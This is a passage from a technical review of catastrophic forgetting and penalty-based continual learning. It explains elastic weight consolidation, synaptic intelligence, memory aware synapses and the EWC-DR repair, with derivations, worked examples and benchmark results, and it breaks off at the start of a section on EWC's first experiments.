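# Catastrophic forgetting and knowledge transfer under penalty-based finetuning: elastic weight consolidation, synaptic intelligence and their limits

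## Sequential finetuning and catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose what it learned on earlier tasks when it trains on a new one. A network that has learned to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, and then trains only on 2s and 3s, may soon label every image a 2 or a 3. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies tend to retrain from scratch on all their data, because a quick update on new data alone damages the network. Retraining a large network takes a great deal of data and computing power. Continual learning is the field that looks for more efficient ways to keep a network up to date. Two of its best-known methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI), add a penalty during training for changing the parameters that mattered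 most for earlier tasks.

### Why learning a new task damages an old one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights on the connections between the network's units. A loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. Finetuning continues this procedure on new data, starting from the parameter values that earlier training produced.

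Suppose a network has learned task A and is now finetuned on task B. The loss includes only B's examples, so its gradient contains no information about A. An invented example with two weights shows how this can cause forgetting. Let A's loss be 10(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)², which depends heavily on w₁ and only slightly on w₂. Training on A ends at the minimum, w₁ = w₂ = 1. Let B's loss be (w₁ + w₂)², which is zero wherever the two weights sum to zero. B's gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent lowers them together until both reach 0, which raises A's loss from 0 to 10.1. B's loss is also zero at w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, where A's loss is only 0.4, but training on B's loss alone gives no reason to prefer that point.

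Real networks have many more parameters, which should make such compromises easier to find. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), who introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that many parameter settings give the same performance, so a good solution for B probably lies close to the solution for A. Plain finetuning, which continues training without protecting earlier tasks, has no mechanism for finding that solution.

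In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a network 17 addition facts involving the number one, then 17 involving the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after ten and to zero by 15. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found similarly rapid forgetting of well-learned items. Early researchers had thought interference might be mild, and in 1986 Hinton and colleagues suggested that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. French's review traced the forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets these networks generalise.

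That diagnosis still holds. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) notes that tasks with entirely separate parameters would not interfere. But the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reviews evidence that larger networks forget less than small ones, and that pretraining on broad data reduces forgetting further without eliminating it. Much of the classic evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch, so its numbers do not carry over directly to today's large models.

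### Known and unknown task identity

Experiments in this field train a network on a task sequence, which is a series of datasets or environments learned one after another, with earlier data no longer available. Researchers often make one by splitting an existing dataset. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but shuffles the pixels with a different fixed permutation for each.

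The same sequence of tasks can be easy or nearly impossible, depending on whether the network is given the task's identity at test time. In task-incremental learning, the identity is given, and the network only has to choose among that task's answers. For the first task of Split MNIST, it decides whether an image shows a 0 or a 1. The usual design gives each task its own output layer, or "head", on top of layers that all tasks share. In class-incremental learning, the network must infer the identity, so it has to choose among all ten digits. Domain-incremental learning is an intermediate case, in which the identity is unknown but irrelevant because every task has the same possible answers, such as "even" and "odd".

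van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, ran the same methods on Split MNIST in all three settings. EWC's average accuracy over the five tasks was 98.6% with known identity, 64.0% with identity unknown but irrelevant, and 20.0% when the network had to infer it. Plain finetuning scored 19.9% in that last setting. Either score is about what a network would get if it classified the last two digits perfectly and the other eight never.

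The collapse is only partly due to forgetting. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, never sees a 1 and a 2 during the same stage of training, so it could preserve both distinctions perfectly and still be unable to tell 1 from 2. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, suspect that this is why penalties on their own fail in the class-incremental setting. Ke and Liu (2022), in *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks*, call this problem inter-task class separation and treat it as a separate challenge from forgetting.

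Known task identity, by contrast, makes retention look easier than it is in many applications. Plain finetuning reached 87.2% accuracy on Split MNIST in that setting, where guessing would give 50%. Training a new network for every task would also trivially avoid forgetting when task identity is known.

### What the baselines can and cannot show

Researchers judge a continual learning method against three baselines: that trivial solution, plain finetuning, and joint training, in which one network trains on all the tasks at once. The table gives the average test accuracy of each baseline on Split CIFAR-100 in the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues.

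| Baseline | Identity known | Identity unknown but irrelevant | Identity must be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| Separate network per task | 76.8% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Joint training | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

Separate networks cannot forget, because later training never changes them. Their scores show how well each task can be learned alone, so they are the natural reference for judging whether earlier tasks helped or hindered a later one. The scores don't show whether one network could retain all the tasks, and the task's identity is needed to select the right network. In this comparison, the separate networks split a single parameter budget, so each was smaller than the shared network. Full-sized networks would have set a higher baseline but needed much more storage. Chen and Liu (2018), in a textbook chapter also titled *Continual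 Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe a variant that copies an existing network and finetunes the copy for each new task. Because those copies start with knowledge from earlier training, their scores do not measure how well a task can be learned alone.

Plain finetuning shows how much a network loses when nothing protects its earlier tasks, and how well it learns a new task when nothing constrains its parameters. However, it is a low standard for success. On Split CIFAR-100 with known task identity, EWC scored 76.3%, about 15 points above plain finetuning but half a point below separate networks. Van de Ven and colleagues consider separate networks the more appropriate minimum for this setting.

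A network that scores poorly on an old task after plain finetuning may still retain knowledge of it. French's review describes networks that failed every old item but relearned them very quickly, although later work found that forgetting was not always so superficial. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites modern studies in which the damage is concentrated near the output, while earlier layers still hold usable information about old tasks. In such cases, retraining the output layer can recover much of the lost performance. Accuracy measures what the network can do when tested, which is usually what a user cares about, but it is a weaker guide to what the parameters still contain.

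Joint training can test whether a network has enough capacity for all the tasks. It mixes their examples together, which sequential finetuning cannot do because earlier data is unavailable. If the network learns all the tasks well this way, it has enough capacity for them, and its failure on the same tasks in sequence must have another cause. Van de Ven and colleagues use this reasoning in their 2024 chapter to rule out limited capacity as the explanation for catastrophic forgetting in their two-task illustration. A poor joint result is harder to interpret, since training on many tasks at once can fail for reasons other than limited capacity.

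*Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?* (2022) argues that joint training, which researchers commonly call the upper bound for continual learning, is a valuable baseline but not necessarily a ceiling. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) showed that forgetting need not account for the whole gap below joint training. Their network first learned to separate odd from even digits in clean images, then small from large digits in noisy images. It was then tested on separating odd from even digits in noisy images, which required combining what it had learned from both tasks. To remove the effect of forgetting, the researchers saved a copy of the network after each task and trained a simple classifier on the combined internal features of both copies. This classifier did better than plain finetuning but worse than joint training.

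The saved copies had lost nothing, so forgetting could not explain the remaining difference. Hess and colleagues attribute it to "co-observation", meaning that a network trained on all the data together can learn features that are useful for every part of it. They found the same pattern when they divided ordinary image datasets at random into four chunks, with no change of task. Two saved copies are not quite the same as one ideal network that forgets nothing, but their checks suggested that this mattered little. A method could therefore retain everything and still perform worse than joint training.

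*Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (Momeni and Liu, 2025) surveys methods that use large pretrained models and match the accuracy of joint training on text and image classification. Those results depend on features the model learned before the task sequence began, so they do not show that a penalty alone can close the gap with joint training for a network trained from scratch.

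### Retention, plasticity, transfer and capacity

Restricting changes to a network's parameters preserves what they encode but leaves less freedom to learn anything new, while letting them change has the opposite effect. Researchers call this tension the stability–plasticity dilemma. An average score can hide it completely. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues note that a network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that learned the old task and then did not change. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) accordingly calls for assessing stability and plasticity together over time.

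Even those two measurements leave something out. It helps to ask four questions about any method:

- Does the network keep the old task? This is retention. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, measure its opposite, forgetting, as performance at the end of a task's own training minus performance at the end of the whole sequence. A positive number means a loss.
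- Can the network still learn the new task? This is plasticity. A penalty can reduce it, but so can a long history of ordinary training with no penalty at all.
- Does the old task help with the new one? This is forward transfer, which compares learning a task after others with learning it alone.
- Is there room for both? This is capacity, which depends on the network and the tasks, not on how tightly a particular method holds the parameters.

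Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on Permuted MNIST, one permutation after another. With plain finetuning, the network learned the new permutation but forgot the old one. With a uniform penalty, which penalizes changes to every parameter equally, it kept most of its performance on the old permutation but could not learn the new one properly. With EWC, which penalizes changes to some parameters much more than others, it learned the new permutation well without forgetting the old one.

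The uniform penalty thus gave fairly good retention but poor plasticity. The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since EWC learned both in a network of the same size. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write that the uniform penalty left little "spare capacity" for the new task, but the actual limit was how far the penalty let the weights move. They also found that tasks shared weights in the layers near the output, even when the permutations were very different. Shared weights make forward transfer possible, but only a comparison with learning the new permutation alone could show whether the old one made it easier to learn.

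Methods for reducing forgetting trade off these four properties differently. Penalty methods such as EWC and SI discourage changes to important parameters, while related methods such as Learning without Forgetting penalise changes to the network's outputs. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into the new training data. Other methods freeze the parameters used for old tasks or add new parameters for each new task. EWC and SI need no old examples and do not enlarge the network, but they depend on a good estimate of which parameters matter most to the old tasks.

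## How EWC and synaptic intelligence choose which parameters to protect

EWC and SI both train a network on a new task by minimising a loss with two parts:

loss on the new task + strength × Σᵢ importanceᵢ × (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and aᵢ is its anchor, the value it had when training on the earlier task ended. The importance estimates how much performance on the earlier task would drop if that parameter changed. The strength is a single number that researchers tune by trial and error. Importance multiplied by strength gives the parameter's stiffness. The term comes from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who compare the penalty to a spring that pulls the parameters back towards the old solution.

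The two methods differ mainly in how they calculate each parameter's importance. EWC does this after training on a task, based on the network's behaviour at the final parameter values. SI adds up importance during training, based on how much each parameter contributes to reducing the loss.

### From Bayes' rule to the EWC penalty

The derivation of EWC treats training as a search for the most probable parameter values given the data. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities in the light of new evidence, shows how to combine the data from task A with the data from task B:

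log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the parameters θ given both datasets. On the right, p(B | θ) is the probability that a network with parameters θ assigns to B's correct answers, and its negative logarithm is the ordinary training loss on B. The last term does not contain θ, so it doesn't affect which θ is best. The remaining term, p(θ | A), is the posterior after task A and serves as the prior for task B. It contains all the information about θ that A's data provides, so a network trained with this exact prior could learn B without A's examples and without catastrophic forgetting.

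Nobody can calculate or store that distribution for a large network, so EWC replaces it with a much simpler approximation in several steps. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) explains these steps more fully than the original paper.

**The Laplace approximation.** Suppose that training on A ended at a minimum, a. The slope there is zero, so close to a the negative log posterior looks like a bowl:

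−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½(θ − a)ᵀH(θ − a) + constant

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature of the bowl in every direction. Treating the posterior this way replaces it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on a. Where the curvature is high, the bell is narrow and the data constrain the parameter's value tightly. The approximation is good only near a, and only if training reached a minimum.

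**The Fisher information in place of the Hessian.** The Hessian is costly to compute, and away from a minimum some of its curvatures can be negative. EWC uses the Fisher information instead. For parameter i it is

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

where the average runs over A's inputs x and over the answers y, weighted by the probabilities that the trained network itself gives them. A large Fᵢ means that a small change in the parameter noticeably changes the network's output probabilities. The formula needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training already computes, and it can never be negative. It matches the curvature of A's loss if the network's predicted probabilities are the true ones. Huszár writes the result as H ≈ N·F plus the curvature of the original prior, where N is the number of examples in A. EWC leaves that original prior out.

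A full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, or a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per parameter. This diagonal approximation ignores interactions between parameters. Suppose A's loss were 5(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², which depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would leave A's loss unchanged, but the diagonal penalty would be 10. Raising both by 1 would increase A's loss by 20, and the penalty would still be 10.

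**A tunable strength in place of the sample size.** The derivation says that N should multiply F. With finite data, however, the Laplace approximation tends to make the posterior too narrow, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced N with a constant λ that they could adjust. The final loss is

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)²

It requires two stored numbers per parameter, the anchor and the importance, and none of A's data.

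### A worked example with two weights

Suppose task A's loss is 5(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.05(θ₂ − 1)². Its optimum is at (1, 1), and its curvatures are 10 for θ₁ and 0.1 for θ₂. Let task B's loss be ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², which is zero wherever θ₁ + θ₂ = 4. Training on B starts from (1, 1), where B's loss is 2.

The uniform L2 penalty is a useful comparison because it gives every parameter the same stiffness s. It adds (s/2) Σᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)² to the new loss. This resembles weight decay, a standard technique for keeping weights small, but pulls weights towards their anchors instead of zero. In the table, s is 5.05, the average of the two curvatures, and EWC uses the curvatures as importances, with λ = 1.

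| Method | Change in θ₁ | Change in θ₂ | Rise in A's loss | B's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform L2, stiffness 5.05 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.018 | 1.80 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

B's gradient pushes equally on both weights, so each weight moves until the pull of its penalty balances that push. EWC's penalty coefficient for θ₁ is 100 times that for θ₂, so θ₂ moves 100 times as far, and nearly all the improvement on B comes from moving it. The uniform penalty restrains θ₂ much too strongly and θ₁ too weakly, and it does worse on both tasks. Changing λ would change how far the weights move but not the 100-to-1 ratio between their movements.

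EWC does so well here because every approximation in its derivation happens to be exact. Task A's loss is exactly quadratic, with no interaction between the weights, so the penalty equals A's loss and EWC reaches the same point as joint training on A and B.

Even perfect importances cannot help when both tasks need different values for the same weight. Suppose that B's loss is instead ½(θ₁ − 3)², so that only θ₁ matters. EWC then moves θ₁ by just 0.18, which lowers B's loss from 2 to 1.65. Cutting λ to 0.1 lets θ₁ move by 1 and lowers B's loss to 0.5, but A's loss rises by 5. *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, a tutorial by Aich (2021), states the underlying assumption that some region of parameter values must work well for all the tasks.

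### One penalty per task, or one for all

When a network learns a third task, EWC has to protect two earlier ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a new penalty after each task, with its own importances and anchor, and van de Ven and colleagues used the same form in their 2022 comparison. Huszár showed that adding a separate penalty for each task counts the earliest data more than once.

Using a separate EWC penalty for each earlier task counts the first task twice, as an example with a single weight shows. If task A's loss is ½θ² and task B's is ½(θ − 1)², EWC with λ = 1 learns A, ending at 0, and then B, ending at 0.5, the best compromise between the two. Before learning task C, EWC adds a penalty for each earlier task. A's penalty pulls towards 0 and B's pulls towards 0.5, so together they pull towards 0.25. This favours A too much, because the anchor at 0.5 already reflected A's penalty.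 Huszár's correction uses a single penalty anchored at the latest parameters and adds together the importances of all earlier tasks. In the example, this penalty is centred on 0.5 with a curvature of 2, which matches the sum of the two original losses. Researchers may not notice the bias in experiments, because giving later tasks a larger λ can partly cancel it.

*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) builds on this correction with online EWC, which keeps one anchor and one running total of importance, F\*, updated after each task as F\* ← γF\* + F. The new task's loss then gains the single term (λ/2) Σᵢ γF\*ᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)². The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes the protection of old tasks fade gradually. Online EWC also rescales each task's Fisher information to a common size, since networks with more deterministic outputs otherwise produce larger values. For a sequence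 of 50 handwritten alphabets, online EWC stored 446,000 numbers and the original version 11.1 million. However, online EWC doesn't pull the network back towards its oldest anchors, and in a small test on Permuted MNIST, the original EWC kept higher accuracy on the first task.

### Ways of computing the Fisher information

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe in detail how they computed the Fisher information, and later researchers have computed it in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares the most common ones.

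The exact calculation of the Fisher information takes a separate gradient for every training example and every possible class, then weights the squared gradients by the network's predicted probabilities. A faster version draws one class at random from those probabilities. The "empirical Fisher" uses only the correct class. Many popular software libraries simplify this further by adding up the gradients of a whole batch of examples before squaring them. Positive and negative gradients can then cancel, so a parameter that matters to many examples may appear unimportant.

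On Split MNIST with task identity known, every version reached about 99% accuracy once van de Ven had found the best λ for it, against 85.4% with no penalty. The best λ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of photographs into five tasks, separated the versions a little more:

| Fisher calculation | Accuracy | Training time |
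|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 seconds |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 seconds |
| One sampled class | 83.8% | 817 seconds |
| Correct class only | 83.3% | 817 seconds |
| Correct class, batched | 83.4% | 667 seconds |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 seconds |

The standard errors on the EWC scores are about 0.7 points, so the advantage of the exact calculation is modest. The effect on λ matters more in practice, because a researcher who copies λ from another paper but computes the Fisher information differently could make the penalty far too weak or far too strong, and then blame EWC for the result. Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly, using fewer examples if time is short.

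### Synaptic intelligence: credit along the training path

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, start from the fact that a small step in the parameters changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all parameters, of gradient times step. Each parameter's term in that sum is its own contribution. SI keeps a running total for each parameter over the whole of training on a task:

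ωₖ = −Σₜ gₖ(t) · Δθₖ(t)

Here gₖ(t) is the gradient for parameter k at step t, and Δθₖ(t) is the change in the parameter at that step. The minus sign makes ωₖ positive when the parameter helped lower the loss. If the steps are small and the gradients accurate, the ωₖ values for all the parameters add up to the total fall in the loss. Each ωₖ is one parameter's share of a path integral, a sum taken along the route the network followed during training.

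A parameter can earn a lot of credit just by travelling a long way, so SI divides the credit by the square of the total distance, Dₖ, between the parameter's starting and final values:

Ωₖ = ωₖ / (Dₖ² + ξ)

The small damping constant ξ prevents division by almost zero when a parameter has barely moved. SI adds the penalty c Σₖ Ωₖ(θₖ − aₖ)² to the new task's loss, where c sets the penalty's strength. Without damping, and with c = 1, moving a parameter back to where it started would give a penalty of exactly ωₖ, the amount by which the parameter's original movement had lowered the loss. After each task, SI adds the new Ω values to the old ones, moves the anchor to the latest parameters and resets the running totals to zero.

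Task A from the two-weight example shows what the division does. Suppose training on A starts at θ₁ = 0.9 and θ₂ = −1 and follows the gradient smoothly to (1, 1). Moving θ₁ by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.05, while moving θ₂ by 2 lowers it by 0.2. On credit alone, θ₂ looks four times as important as θ₁. Dividing by the squared distances gives 5 for θ₁ and 0.05 for θ₂, the correct ratio of 100 to 1. These values are half the curvatures, but SI's penalty lacks EWC's factor of ½, so the two penalties are equal.

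Damping can distort this result. With ξ = 0.1, the value that Zenke and colleagues used for Permuted MNIST, Ω for θ₁ falls from 5 to about 0.45 because θ₁ moved so little. Ω for θ₂ hardly changes, so the ratio between them shrinks to about 9 to 1.

### Importance along the path and at its end

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it should make little difference whether a method measures importance along the path or at the end. Zenke and colleagues proved that, with smooth gradient descent and no damping, SI recovers the diagonal of the Hessian, up to a constant factor, if the parameters do not interact or if the result is averaged over random starting points. The empirical Fisher does much worse in this case because the gradients, and therefore their squares, are zero at the minimum.

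The curvature of a real network's loss changes during training, so the two kinds of measurement can disagree. An endpoint measure describes the loss only near the final parameters, while a path measure also includes regions the network has since left and depends on where training began. This dependence matters for finetuning because, as Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses*, a pretrained network may rely heavily on weights that hardly change during a new task, and SI will give those weights too little importance.

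SI has a practical advantage over EWC because it calculates importances from gradients and parameter updates that training already produces, while EWC needs a separate pass through the data at the end of each task. Zenke and colleagues found that the two importance measures were correlated and suggested that this might explain why the methods performed similarly on Permuted MNIST.

Memory aware synapses (MAS), which Aljundi and colleagues proposed, is another endpoint measure, but it is based on the network's output instead of the loss. For each input, it calculates how strongly the squared length of the output vector responds to a small change in each parameter. The importance is the average size of that response, Ωᵢ = average of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ|, and the penalty is λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)². The formula doesn't use labels, so MAS can compute importance from unlabelled data, including inputs the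 network receives after deployment. A network that processes video of a single street could then protect the parameters that matter for that street and leave the rest freer to change.

### Parameters that only seemed unimportant

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their importance estimates by training a network to play a single Atari game, such as Breakout, then adding random noise to its weights while it played and recording the score. In one test, the noise was equally large for all weights. In another, it was scaled by the inverse of the Fisher information, so the less important weights changed most, as they would under EWC. In a third, it changed the weights only in directions where the estimated Fisher information was zero, which should not have affected the network's output.

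The network tolerated the inverse-Fisher noise better than the equal noise, whichever game it had learned, so the importances did carry information about which weights mattered. But noise in the supposedly irrelevant directions hurt the score as much as the inverse-Fisher noise did. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that EWC was overconfident that some parameters were unimportant, and suggested this as one possible reason why a network that learned ten games with EWC scored below ten separate networks.

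This kind of error is harmful because EWC shifts change towards weights with low estimated importance. In the two-weight example, θ₂ moved by 1.80, compared with 1 under plain finetuning. If its true importance had been 10 and the estimate 0.1, that move would have raised A's loss by about 16, roughly three times the increase from plain finetuning in the original example.

### Gradient noise in synaptic intelligence

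SI's estimates are flawed in a different way, because gradient noise inflates them. Training normally uses a small random batch of examples at each step, so every gradient is the true gradient plus noise. SI uses the same noisy gradient twice, once to update the parameter and once to calculate the credit for that update. The credit therefore includes the square of the noise, which is never negative and so does not average out. If the true gradient is g and the noise is σ, each step contributes about (g + σ)² when it should contribute g(g + σ). Zenke and colleagues knew that noise would inflate the totals and usually set c below 1 to compensate.

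Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that this was much more than a minor correction. The part of SI's total that came from noise was five to six times as large as the part that measured real progress. Benzing then separated the two by drawing a second, independent batch for the credit calculation. Average accuracies on ten Permuted MNIST tasks and six tasks drawn from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were as follows:

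| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-10/100 |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, noise part only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, noise removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| EWC | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The noise-only version of SI did as well as the full method or slightly better, and removing the noise made SI worse. Under the rationale for SI, the noise-only version should be useless, because it contains no information about which parameters lowered the loss.

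Benzing's explanation is that the noise itself reflects importance. The loss is sensitive to a parameter whose gradient varies widely from batch to batch, and the average squared gradient is close to the Fisher information. The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the square root of its recent average squared gradient. SI's total therefore contains a squared gradient divided by its square root, which leaves approximately the square root of the Fisher information. Benzing showed that MAS also approximates this square root, and measured correlations with it close to 1 for both methods in most tests.

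Taking the square root keeps the ranking of the parameters but shrinks the ratios between their importances. Importances of 10 and 0.1, a ratio of 100 to 1 under EWC, become about 3.2 and 0.32, a ratio of 10 to 1. Benzing knew of no theoretical reason to prefer the square root in this setting, and it makes little difference to the results in the table.

Because SI depends on noise and larger batches contain less of it, Benzing predicted that larger batches would harm SI in particular. With batches of 2,048 examples, SI's accuracy on the CIFAR tasks fell from 74.4% to 70.0%, while a version that used the square root of the average squared gradient directly stayed at 74.4%. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of continual learning on brain recordings, extends Benzing's argument to very noisy signals. It concludes that SI's total then depends on how long training lasted, which makes it an unstable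 measure of importance.

### Confident networks and vanishing importance

The Fisher information can underestimate the importance of weights when a network has learned its task very well. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, analyzed this problem in the last layer of a classifier. That layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When EWC uses only the correct label, the importance of the weights feeding the correct class is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the network's probability for that class. As p approaches 1, the importance approaches zero, which Liu and Chang call gradient vanishing.

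An example that the network classifies correctly with p = 0.6 contributes a factor of (1 − p)² = 0.16, and one with p = 0.99 contributes 0.0001, so the uncertain example counts 1,600 times as much. Part of this gap comes from the shortcut of using only the correct label. In the exact Fisher calculation, the factor is p(1 − p), which gives 0.24 and 0.0099, a ratio of about 24. The exact factor still shrinks as the network becomes more confident, but much more slowly.

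A small importance value is accurate for small weight changes, since these hardly affect the loss of a very confident network. But a new task may move the weights a long way, and the loss can be flat near the old solution and steep further out. A quadratic penalty based on the flat region does not account for the steep one.

MAS avoids vanishing gradients when it measures the logits, but Liu and Chang found that it then overprotects some weights, a problem they call redundant protection. The importance of the weights feeding a class is proportional to the absolute value of that class's logit. A large negative logit means that the network gives the class a very low probability, and moderately changing the logit would barely affect the output probabilities. MAS still protects the weights behind it, which leaves less freedom to learn new tasks. The criticism applies less to the version of MAS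 in Benzing's main analysis, which measures the output probabilities.

Liu and Chang's repair, logits reversal, flips the sign of every logit while EWC computes importances, without changing the network's weights or normal predictions. A class with a high logit gets a very low reversed probability, so a confident correct answer produces a large gradient, as a confident mistake normally would. The factor for the correct class is (1 − q)², where q is its reversed probability, and this is close to 1 when the network is confident. For a wrong class, the factor is the square of that class's own reversed probability. Liu and Chang argue that these values stay small, which is true when the reversed probability is spread over many wrong classes. If nine share it equally, each has a factor of about 0.012. With only two classes, however, the single wrong class gets as much importance as the right one.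 The reversed quantity also no longer estimates the curvature of the old task's loss, so the Bayesian derivation does not support it, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

To illustrate the change, Liu and Chang added up the importance of the last layer's weights for images of one CIFAR-100 class. The weights feeding the correct class totalled 0.219 under EWC, 25.48 under MAS and 41.38 under their method, EWC-DR. A larger λ can make up for importances that are uniformly too small, so comparing these totals alone can mislead. As a share of the total for the five classes that Liu and Chang list, the correct class had 56% under EWC, 33% under MAS and 62% under EWC-DR, so EWC's distribution over classes was much closer to EWC-DR's than the raw totals suggest. Changing λ cannot, however, correct the imbalance between confident and uncertain examples.

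### How much the repair improved EWC

Liu and Chang tested EWC-DR on image classification without storing old examples. They used the class-incremental setting, where the network must infer the task's identity. They trained each network from scratch on CIFAR-100, on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, or on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In the "big start" design, the network learned half of the classes first and the rest in ten more steps. In the "equal split" design, it learned all the classes in ten equal tasks. The table gives the final accuracy on all classes.

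| Method | CIFAR-100, big start | CIFAR-100, equal split | ImageNet subset, big start | ImageNet subset, equal split | Tiny-ImageNet, big start | Tiny-ImageNet, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 11.5% | 10.6% | 5.8% | 10.6% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Online EWC | 26.4% | 17.5% | 16.1% | 12.8% | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| SI | 11.3% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| MAS | 29.1% | 23.4% | 13.7% | 24.4% | 15.3% | 11.6% |
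| EWC-DR | 44.9% | 29.4% | 58.9% | 35.0% | 31.4% | 21.5% |

EWC-DR also came first in the versions with five and twenty steps. Its largest gain over EWC in final accuracy was about 55 percentage points, on the ImageNet subset with a large first task and five further steps. Its smallest was just under 7 points, on Tiny-ImageNet with twenty equal tasks.

The size of the gains depends partly on the test setup. In the big-start test, where the first task contains half the classes, a network that remembered those classes and learned nothing afterwards could score up to 50%, which favors a very stiff penalty. The equal-split test is stricter, and the gains there are smaller. The scores also combine remembering old classes with learning new ones, so they do not show how much each contributed.

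The EWC baseline was very weak. Its score of 10.6% on the ImageNet subset with an equal split is about what a network would get if it recognised only the last ten classes. Liu and Chang used PyCIL, a library whose version of EWC squares the summed gradients of whole batches, according to van de Ven. Their code for EWC-DR also squares batch gradients, so this alone does not favour EWC-DR. But the two methods' importances differ so much in size that a fair comparison needs a separately chosen λ for each. Liu and Chang report testing λ from 1,000 to 50,000 for EWC-DR, with the best results between 10,000 and 20,000, but they report no such sweep for EWC. Some of the gap may therefore be due to a poorly chosen λ for EWC.

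A second experiment gives better evidence that the repair improves retention without making new tasks harder to learn. Liu and Chang finetuned a model on four tasks that combine images and text, one after another. The table shows the model's accuracy on each task just after training on it and again after training on all four.

| Task, in order of training | EWC, just after training | EWC, at the end | EWC-DR, just after training | EWC-DR, at the end |
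|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about images (VQAv2) | 67.9% | 18.7% | 67.7% | 33.6% |
| Checking statements against pairs of photographs (NLVR2) | 72.9% | 52.1% | 72.8% | 66.5% |
| Judging whether an image supports a sentence (SNLI-VE) | 74.6% | 41.8% | 74.6% | 50.9% |
| Visual common sense (VCR) | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

EWC and EWC-DR learned each new task equally well, to within 0.2 points. Forgetting on the photograph-pair task fell from 20.7 points with EWC to 6.3 with EWC-DR, and final average accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.6%. Even with EWC-DR's repaired penalty, the first task lost 34 points.

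Liu and Chang do not present EWC-DR as the best available method. On CIFAR-100, with a large first task and ten further steps, it averaged 62.1% accuracy over the whole sequence, against 65.2% for FeTrIL, which also stores no old images. In a separate comparison on the same sequence, EWC-DR scored 60.9%, against 54.2% for one version of iCaRL, an older method that replays 20 stored images per class.

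## Retention: how much forgetting the penalties prevent

### EWC's first tests: shuffled digits and Atari games

The first evidence for EWC came from Permuted MNIST. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three permutations in sequence, with 20 passes through the data for each. Under plain finetuning, accuracy on the first permutation dropped during training on the second and further during the third. A uniform L2 penalty kept the network from learning new permutations, while EWC let it learn them and retain the old ones.

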